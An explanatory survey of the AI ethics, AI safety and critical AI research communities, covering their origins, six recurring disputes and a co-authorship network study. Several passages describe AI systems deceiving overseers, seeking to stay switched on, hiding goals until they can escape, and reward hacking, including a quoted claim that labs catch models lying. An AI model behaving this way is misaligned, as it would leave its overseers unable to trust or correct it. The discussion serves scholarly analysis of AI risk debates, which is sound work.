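# AI Ethics, AI Safety and Critical AI: Where the Communities Disagree and Where They Work Together

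## The three communities and how they came apart

AI ethics, AI safety and critical AI are three communities of researchers and advocates who study or contest the harms of artificial intelligence. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems in use. AI safety is research and advocacy on keeping advanced AI systems reliable and under human control, including work on catastrophic risk. Critical AI is scholarship and activism, largely from the humanities and social sciences, that questions the power, labour and ideas behind AI, and often the category "AI" itself. The communities have no formal membership, and many people would fit into two of them. Even so, journalists and researchers commonly speak of rival camps, usually just ethics and safety.

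### AI ethics

In February 2018, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that had been running for over four years grew into a full conference, held at New York University's law school. The organizers of the conference, which was renamed ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting, expected more than 450 people at the first one, from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. Its two prize-winning papers illustrate the field's range. One showed how much accuracy a classifier must lose to treat groups fairly. The other was a case study of a risk-prediction tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used in screening calls to its child-maltreatment hotline.

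In that setting, *fairness* concerns whether a system treats one group worse than another, *accountability* concerns who is responsible when it does, and *transparency* concerns whether the person affected can find out why. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) links the rise of the area to concern about AI in "socially consequential domains", and child protection is one. The conference's first programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers; ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* gives 217 for 2025.

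The field's other main conference, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also began in 2018. Its programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy (Caliskan, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*). Outside universities, typical organisations in the field include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Algorithmic Justice League in the United States and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

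### AI safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could bring about human extinction. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into an engineering agenda with five items:

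- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure of success without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning good behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

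Most AI safety researchers are computer scientists, but the field also includes philosophers and, increasingly, governance researchers. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has shaped the field's priorities. Safety researchers ask, for example, whether a model is pursuing a goal its developers never intended, and whether the developers would notice. According to Roytburg and Miller, when a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and historical inequities that the system reproduces.

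AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) took its ethics papers directly from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, but for safety it had to extend an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, some of it never formally published. The better-known advocacy and research groups include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The British government runs an AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Much of the community works at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose products it worries about.

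Researchers disagree about how much the word "safety" covers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, defines the field by its focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he says the field differs from AI ethics mostly in emphasis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want a much wider definition that includes all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and only those. Research on biased algorithms would then be safety research, though they concede that many people in the field do not talk or act as if it were.

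### Critical AI

Critical AI is harder to define, partly because its researchers are spread across media studies, sociology, history, literature and science and technology studies. They publish in books and humanities journals as well as at FAccT. *AI for Everyone?* (Verdegem, 2021) collects critical perspectives on AI and appeared in a book series about power structures, digital capitalism and ideology, which are typical concerns of the community. Its researchers ask who owns the models, who labels the training data and for what pay, and who gains when people agree to call a piece of statistical software "intelligent". Representative homes for this work include the AI Now Institute in New York, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, and the journal *Critical AI*.

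Surveys of the field often treat critical AI as part of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller list critical theory among the roots of AI ethics and compare only two communities. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, place "sociotechnical skepticism", the view that stresses the unacceptable risks of AI systems, at one extreme of the ethics debate. This grouping has some basis. The Montreal institute's most recent annual survey, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, edited by Butalid and Wright (2026), has the subtitle "Power, Fracture, Resistance", which would also suit a work of critical theory.

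But many critical authors regard ethics programmes as part of the problem. They argue that published principles, advisory boards and research grants let companies look responsible while holding off binding law, a charge often called "ethics washing". The suspicion had some basis, since Google and Facebook Research helped fund the 2018 conference in New York, alongside the MacArthur Foundation, though FAccT now has a sponsorship policy. Because of this dispute, a study that counts critical work as ethics will report a single camp even though some of the people in it see themselves as opposed to others.

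### From 2018 to late 2026

AI ethics and AI safety were never one field, so "came apart" is slightly misleading. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal growth of both to the mid-2010s and gives them separate origins. The two fields had little to do with each other, but after 2018 they became competitors, at least in public.

The FAccT and AIES conferences, founded in 2018, gave ethics researchers their own venues and careers. By January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh already saw a gap, and they published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on bridging "near- and long-term concerns". The dispute at Google over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper followed in the winter of 2020–21. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working in AI safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise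 each other". Häggström considers the remark overstated but truer than one might wish.

The communities quarrelled openly in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May a shorter statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority. AI ethics and critical AI researchers responded that both drew attention away from harms already under way. In November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute, using the safety community's name for both.

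Since then, according to Bo and colleagues, the safety field has widened in response to its critics and now includes governance research and the study of whole systems rather than models alone. In March 2026, safety groups and trade unions endorsed the same declaration. Yet in August 2026 Bo and colleagues still found "two dominant yet divisive camps", and Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations in their network data were within one field or the other.

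### Boundary work and epistemic communities

*Boundary work* means the things people say and do to mark who belongs to a field and whose claims count in it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 to describe how scientists set science apart from non-science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give examples from AI: deciding who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status, and which ways of framing a problem deserve funding.

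None of this need be cynical, but it has consequences either way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the borders of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with and which of them governments invite as experts. Their own proposal to count bias research as safety research is also boundary work, since it expands the field of safety. An ethics researcher might feel included by the proposal or see it as a takeover of their field.

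In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas gave what became the standard definition of an *epistemic community* as a network of people who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. AI safety fits this definition fairly well, given its common literature and early ties to effective altruism. AI ethics fits less well, because a statistician measuring error rates and an ethnographer interviewing data workers may share values and policy aims without agreeing on what counts as evidence.

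### Four meanings of "divide"

People who call the field divided can mean at least four things. The first is that the communities study different *topics*, such as bias in hiring software or deception by language models. The second is that researchers have different *collaborators* and seldom write papers with anyone from another community. The third is that the communities hold different *beliefs*, especially about how likely AI is to escape human control. The fourth is that they have different *political allies*, meaning the groups they sign letters with, take money from and lobby with.

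These do not have to go together. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers working on transparency and safety researchers working on interpretability both try to make opaque models understandable. They can do so for years without meeting. Two co-authors of a paper on auditing may hold opposite views about extinction. An alliance also does not imply a shared research agenda. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is endorsed by groups as different as the Future of Life Institute, Pause AI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

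Each meaning needs its own evidence. The text of papers can show what people study, and co-authorship records show whom they work with. Studying beliefs requires surveys and interviews, since a paper's subject is a poor guide to its author's views on extinction. Signatures, grants and lobbying records can show alliances. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging problems, bridging communities and bridging worldviews. They offer evidence only on problems and leave the question about communities to fieldwork. This caution is justified because low co-authorship alone is weak evidence of hostility, since people in unrelated fields such as botany and astronomy also rarely write papers together.

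### The objection that there are no two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject the two-camp picture. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to show that they are describing stereotypes. The stereotypical Ethics researcher cares about present social harms, sees their roots as social and thinks AI is overhyped, while the stereotypical Alignment researcher cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and thinks the hype is justified.

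They give several reasons for thinking that real people do not sort this way. The debate covers many separate questions, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether openly released models are dangerous. Answers may correlate with the supposed camps, but many people hold combinations that match neither stereotype. Other groups fit in neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers and the "e/acc" movement, which wants AI development to go faster. Political and demographic identities also cut across all these groups.

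The usual labels make matters worse because they are misleading. Discrimination is called a "near-term" problem but may last for decades, and loss of control is called "long-term" but could do serious damage within ten years. Häggström wants to drop both terms for much the same reason. Calling one side "ethics" is also misleading, since the longtermism that many safety researchers hold is itself a position in moral philosophy.

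Bristow and colleagues also have a practical worry, that researchers who keep hearing there are two camps may start to behave as if there were. Political scientists call it *ideological sorting* when opinions line up into mutually exclusive groups, and they treat it as a risk factor for destructive conflict.

This is persuasive as an account of individuals but less complete as an account of the whole field. Bristow and colleagues list real differences in the probability people assign to uncontrollable AI, in moral priorities, in academic culture and in how much control they think developers have. They also don't measure how common the mixed positions are. They believe that opponents of bridge-building are a minority but give no count to support this, and they withheld the references to those opponents to protect individuals. Opinions could vary along a dozen dimensions and still cluster in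 two groups, with few people in between. Surveys and network studies can test whether they do.

### People and bodies in more than one community

Some people work in or with more than one of these communities. Gebru belongs to both AI ethics and critical AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI alignment researcher at MIT, signed ACM FAccT's 2023 statement on AI harms along with Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Partnership on AI's European Steering Committee includes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, alongside representatives of OpenAI, Amazon and Mastercard.

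The most deliberate attempt to unite the communities in one organization is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian body and IASEAI affiliate, a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, after momentum from the Bletchley summit had stalled, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. Marcus sits on its Council, as does Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate. The first conference, in Paris in February 2025, had over 40 talks and ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that the second, at UNESCO's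 Paris headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries.

IASEAI's membership does seem to be mixed. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it has a substantial technical safety contingent. Their 93 survey respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 people in governance and 10 in normative work. The respondents were not a random sample of the membership, but a one-sided association would have been very unlikely to produce this mix.

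Much of the money, however, comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million for general support, and another page from the institute with the same title lists a further $1.95 million in July 2026. Critical AI also fits less well in the association than ethics does. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, took part in the 2025 conference. But IASEAI's mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", which assumes that people should be building those systems at all, and many critical scholars would want to debate that first.

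## What the communities argue about

Six disputes recur in the communities' own writing: whether people should build advanced AI at all, what evidence policy may be based on, how capable AI will become, what causes its harms, who may define safety, and whether anyone can act on a demand for justice. The best-known complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This is mostly a claim about public attention, so researchers can test it with experiments and counts of media coverage.

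### May policy rest on harms that have not happened?

AI ethics grew out of measurements of systems in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists some of the best-known results: face-analysis software with error rates that varied by race and gender, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models with a covert prejudice against a dialect. In such cases, a researcher can say whom the system harmed and measure again after a repair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two literatures and found that AI safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harms.

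One reason to insist on documented harm is accountability. When a rule targets a forecast, it is hard to show that the rule has failed, and forecasters gain a lot of influence over the law. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that experiments on today's models bear on future catastrophes only if the lessons carry over, for example from models that only produce text to other kinds of model, and that researchers have to show this case by case.

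The obvious reply is that documenting an irreversible harm comes too late to help. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the Lex Fridman podcast that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but not from extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses the interview. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points to climate change, whose costs fall mostly on people who do not exist yet. This was even more true in the late 1980s, when the modern consensus was forming.

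The comparison with climate change is weaker than it seems, because climatologists had well-tested physics and nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would take control. But in other fields, hardly anyone insists that harm must occur before regulators act. Drug regulators, for example, require trials before a medicine goes on sale. The communities' underlying disagreement is about who carries the burden of proof and how good a forecast has to be to shift it.

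### Will AI systems become powerful enough to escape control?

Häggström sets out the safety case as a set of premises. A machine far better than humans at the cognitive skills needed to take over the world is possible, and people could build one in the not-too-distant future. Unless its developers align its goals with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. If these premises hold, building ever more capable systems without a working method of alignment risks disaster.

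The premise about goals rests on two further ideas. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent machine will not automatically be kinder. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, gathering resources, and hiding one's intentions until it is safe to reveal them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the early signs are already visible. "We're catching our AIs lying," Kokotajlo said in an interview quoted by Prospect, adding that neither their instructions nor their intended training called for it.

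Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said on the same podcast as Yampolskiy that AI capability will grow gradually enough for countermeasures to keep pace. He expects personal AI assistants to block hostile AI much as spam filters block junk mail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a related objection, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which holds that people will have many chances to step in. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a "separate species".

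Progress in 2026 has narrowed this dispute. In 2024 a sceptic could deny that very capable machines were coming soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, the ability Häggström considers especially crucial. Their remaining doubt is about open-ended work. They see a "growing chasm" between it and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has advanced rapidly. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trials with better models, so they evidently regard the result as provisional.

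They also argue that people and organizations adapt slowly, and that this will limit the pace of change whatever the models can do. This is plausible as an account of the economy, but it is a weaker answer to the fear of losing control, because a system that conceals its goals could be dangerous inside its developer's laboratory, before hospitals and courts adopt it. The year's gains in capability also provide little evidence about Häggström's premise on goals, which needs separate evidence.

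### Is the cause technical or institutional?

If a welfare agency buys software to cut its caseload, a more accurate model will cut it more efficiently, and the harm will come from a system working as intended. Wang (2024) makes this point in *Contesting AI Safety* about automated social services and hiring, where the systems' standard operating procedures harm marginalized groups. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) trace the harm further back, to the dominant vision of autonomous machines that outperform people, partly because that vision tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions "in an engineering elite".

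Some failures, however, would occur under any owner. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what their training text contains. A cooperative or a public university that trained a model on that text would have the same problem. The safety community's larger worry also applies to any owner, since good intentions will not be enough if nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goals.

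Roytburg and Miller describe the two outlooks as concerns with control and with justice, and call them complementary because a truly safe system must be just. But a perfectly controllable system would also obey an unjust owner, which is what people who blame institutions fear. The two diagnoses fit together better as parts of one causal sequence, because competition between companies, an institutional fact, can push a company to release a system with technical faults it already knows about.

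### Who may define safety?

Wang compares how two American documents treat safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety issues. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, an idea loose enough that different groups can work with it together while disagreeing about its definition. This looseness makes cooperation easier, but it also gives power to whoever writes the definition that is adopted.

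According to Silva and Oduro, frontier developers, government safety institutes and research nonprofits now write it. Many developers publish safety frameworks that say which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. These frameworks share a focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for racial discrimination in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats one type of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all of humanity. They think the AI safety community does the same when it decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

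Two companies include discrimination alongside other dangers in their frameworks, although a developer could argue that the law already covers discrimination in housing and jobs, and that the frameworks exist for dangers with no regulator of their own. Nvidia's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

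### Does the ancestry of an idea count against it?

The angriest part of the legitimacy dispute is about where AI safety came from. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of them look forward to enhanced humans, settlement in space or superhuman machines. Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

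In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, became the industry's goal. They argue that the values behind much of the project come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's "boosters" and its "doomers" to the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies.

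The eugenics critique works best as an explanation of blind spots, because an idea can be true even if its origins are bad. If a field's founders cared about intelligence and the fate of the species as a whole, one would expect its idea of catastrophe to leave out harms to particular groups. Silva and Oduro looked for this omission in conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The number is so low partly because of their method. They put each paper in exactly one class, and their definitions list discrimination under ethics, so a paper about a racist model would usually count as ethics whoever wrote it. The result shows what the prevailing definition of safety leaves out, but it cannot show that eugenics is the reason.

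Brennan concedes that the label captures assumptions that some opponents share. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both hold beliefs that an outsider would find strange, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all seven. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but aren't transhumanists. Brennan also finds little evidence that people in these movements act on their more alarming thought experiments.

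Brennan then argues that the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." But one of Brennan's own examples suggests that philosophy matters much more when the probability of extinction is low than when it is high. Brennan says that if climate change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity, a longtermist should consider banning airplanes for a while, while other people should give the climate only somewhat more priority than they do now.

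Bristow and colleagues reply by distinguishing the *concept* of AI safety, which is general and vague like the concept of justice, from a particular *conception* of it. Critics of TESCREAL object to one detailed conception, which includes a view about AGI's place in history, and other people can develop better ones. This seems right. A field's suspect origins are a good reason to check which harms it ignores, but they are not evidence about whether a model would resist being switched off.

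### Are calls for justice too general to build on?

Under what Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument", an engineer who hears a call for justice or inclusivity may not know what to change in the model, and a critique of a whole social system is hard to turn into a training procedure. Silva and Oduro partly agree. They write that AI ethics has often fallen into "traps" that made its work ineffective, because researchers misunderstood how social factors shape technology or how the technology works in practice.

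One reply to the Scoping Argument is that legislatures often turn vague ideals into usable rules. Wang's example is the EU's AI Act, which restricts facial recognition and some other uses outright and did not require a formula for justice. Gebru and Torres go further. In an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI. By that measure, "safe AGI" is a vaguer specification than "fair hiring software". Häggström would not accept that conclusion, but he wrote in 2024 that no one had yet presented a convincing plan for alignment. The Scoping Argument is a fair criticism of some ethics papers, but safety researchers are badly placed to use it against the whole field.

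### Critical AI's charge against both

Ethics researchers ask how to make AI fair, and safety researchers ask how to control it. Critical AI scholars object that both questions accept the industry's picture of what AI is. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It began in a 1950s grant proposal, where it tied together unrelated research topics for the benefit of a funder, and today it covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation and face matching. Grouping these suggests that a single technology can do them all, which helps to sell it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects similar challenges to the ideas of intelligence and generality.

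The criticism extends to ethics. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call responsible use "an untenable middle ground", since the problems they object to lie in the systems and the companies behind them rather than in any one user's conduct.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has mostly hated, mocked or ignored AI when it should have been working out what AI could do to people's lives. This may be unfair to the movement as a whole, but even if "intelligence" is a poorly defined category, the systems placed in it can still be dangerous. Häggström's argument requires only that AI have abilities relevant to taking control, and an auditor can test a particular model for those abilities without deciding whether it is "intelligent".

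The charge is harder to dismiss when read as a point about politics. Thousands of people working to make AGI safe may help make it look inevitable, even if many of them would prefer that nobody built it.

### Should AI safety cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that redrawing the field would remove much of the quarrel. They use *conceptual engineering*, a philosophical method that asks what a concept is for and then which version of it would do the job best. A concept of AI safety, they say, should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm. They compare three candidates:

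- the Safety Conception, their own wide definition, which takes in all research on reducing harm from AI;
- the Catastrophic Conception, on which it deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophes from future systems;
- the Engineering Conception, on which it includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the narrower conceptions of AI safety arbitrary. Much accepted safety research, such as work on making models robust to attack, concerns present systems and has no special link to extinction. Theoretical arguments about power-seeking machines are central to the field but are not engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also imagine three research communities, each organized around one of the conceptions. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, while the other two rule out some useful projects in advance, so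 the first should prevent the most harm. Catastrophic risks would still rank first in that community if they deserve the most effort, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect they would not. In practice, they want shared conferences and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

The argument about explanation is good, but the one about harm is weaker. A community that always picks the most useful project will do more good than one that doesn't, more or less by definition. Real funders would have to estimate how much harm each project prevents, and the communities disagree about those estimates. The comparison also assumes that AI safety is the only field working on harm. A narrow safety field need not leave bias neglected if a separate ethics field studies it, just as cardiologists don't leave cancer neglected by specializing in the heart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note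 that keeping communities apart can preserve independent lines of inquiry that a forced merger would dilute.

The proposal also leaves out some of what its intended beneficiaries care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into talk of harm reduction, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people a system has already harmed. Their definition would make bias research part of AI safety but exclude the dispute over who decides. The proposal makes a good case for joint technical work, but it does not settle whose priorities should come first.

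### Positions that fit no camp

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for a *sociotechnical* view, on which a system's safety depends on the institutions and people around it as well as on its design. On this view, technologists alone should not decide which risks count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the editorial as one of many proposals to broaden the field, but it would change who decides which harms the field considers as well as widening the list. The editorial leaves open what should happen when the public and the specialists disagree about a danger that only the specialists can measure.

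Existential risk is usually linked to sudden disaster, and the philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh sets an *accumulative* hypothesis beside this *decisive* one. Smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, could build up until they pass a critical threshold. One might imagine manipulation, surveillance and job losses each weakening the institutions that would otherwise have contained the others. If this is right, some ethics research is already research on existential risk. But societies also recover from harm, and unless someone shows that the damage compounds and roughly where the threshold lies, almost any harm could be called existential.

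Kapoor and colleagues chart views on AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow that transformation. Many AI company chiefs score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI progress as the main way to stay safe. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both. They want institutional reform and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, with societal resilience at the centre.

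The chart usefully separates two beliefs that people tend to hold together, but it deals less well with conflicts of interest. Kapoor and colleagues say self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and they cite resistance to the cars as an example of the status quo blocking progress. A taxi driver may accept the safety figures and still object to losing their livelihood, and a critical scholar would ask who gets to decide that this objection is a bottleneck.

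### Facts, values and strategy

Disputes like these mix questions of fact, value and strategy, since people who agree on facts and values can still disagree about what to do first. Koçak and colleagues tried to measure this mix. They used several language models to break down what guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk, then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. Values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI and human relationships, though that sample was small.

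This supports the view that evidence could shift views in the capability dispute, but it is a poor guide to the other five disputes. The podcast leans towards technology, and the study compares optimists with pessimists, so an ethics researcher and a safety researcher who both worry about AI would count as on the same side. People who reject the whole framing, as many critical scholars do, are also unlikely to be represented as a side in the argument.

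All six disputes have a factual part that researchers could study, and all leave something over.

| Dispute | Factual question | Evidence that could settle it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Do warnings about AI come true, and do findings carry over to later models? | Scores for dated past warnings; the same tests on successive models | Moral: how much proof to demand before acting |
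| Capability | Can AI do open-ended research, and does it hide its goals? | Repeated open-ended trials; audits of models with deliberately planted goals | Moral: how much risk of disaster to accept |
| Diagnosis | Does harm follow the model or the institution? | One model in several agencies, and several models in one agency | Strategic: which remedy to fund first |
| Legitimacy | Does a researcher's background predict which harms they study? | Comparison of safety researchers with and without ties to effective altruism | Moral: who should decide what counts as a catastrophe |
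| Tractability | Do calls for justice lead to workable rules? | Tracking of recommendations from publication to use, with harm measured before and after | Strategic: whether to press demands that nobody can yet measure |
| Critical AI's charge | Do "AI" systems have enough in common to assess together? | Tests of whether results on one kind of system predict results on another | Moral: whether to build the systems at all |

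The capability question is the hardest of these to settle, because good behaviour has more than one explanation. A model that never tries to escape may have acceptable goals, may lack the ability, or may be waiting for an opportunity, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. Open-ended trials can help show whether it has the ability. To tell whether it has acceptable goals or is waiting, researchers need a way to check its goals that does not rely on its behaviour when it may detect that it is being watched.

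## Who writes papers with whom

A *co-authorship network* is a graph that links two researchers if they have written a paper together. It is decent evidence of whether people on opposite sides of a published dispute ever work together, which the dispute itself does not show, because co-authors have to agree on a question, a method and a conclusion. It is poor evidence about anything else, since two researchers can read each other's work closely, or share an office, without being linked.

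The main study of this kind is Roytburg and Miller's Mind the Gap!, which first appeared in December 2025 and came out in the proceedings of the second IASEAI conference in July 2026. Its best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics. Judging that number takes a few ideas from network science, which are easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

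### A network of eight authors

Suppose that a group of four safety authors and four ethics authors has 10 co-authorship links. Four links in each field form a ring, so everyone has written with two others in their own field. The other two links connect Ana, one of the safety authors, to two of the ethics authors.

*Homophily* is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Six links involve a safety author, and four of those join two safety authors, so safety's homophily is 67%. The numbers for ethics are the same. The overall figure is higher because the two cross-field links are included in both fields' figures but counted only once in the total.

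Whether 80% is high depends on what chance would produce, which can be estimated with a *null model*, a randomised version of the network. The simplest one keeps the links and shuffles the labels. Eight people make 28 possible pairs, 12 of them within a group, so random labels would put about 43% of the links within a group on average. Only two of the 70 ways to assign four safety and four ethics labels reach 80% (the real one and its mirror image), so chance alone would give a result this strong about 3% of the time.

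Another null model keeps each author's number of links but draws their partners at random. It shows how much of a pattern follows from some people having many collaborators. Newman and Park use it in *Why social networks are different from other types of networks*.

A *shortest path* between two people is the route with the fewest links, or hops. The safety author on the far side of the ring from Ana is two hops from her and three from her ethics co-authors. Ana is a *broker* because every route between the fields runs through her, so the two rings would be disconnected if she left.

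*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) compared co-authorship in computer science with what random mixing would produce, given how many co-authors each person had. White, East Asian and Indian researchers wrote with members of their own group much more than chance would predict. Men and women did not, although some earlier studies had found that men prefer to write with men. Either those studies failed to control for the shape of the network, or computer science differs from other fields.

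### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve venues from 2020 to 2025. The venues were four general machine learning conferences, five natural language processing venues, FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, came out too late to include.

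They then compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. A language model judged from each title and abstract whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They needed this second filter because the keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

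Each remaining paper received a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". By this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and only 609 were mixed. Authors received scores in the same way, based on all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper from the author network because it would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This left 4,564 people, or 22% of the authors. Dropping them is standard practice, but the results cover only researchers with at least two papers, so they are a poor guide to newcomers.

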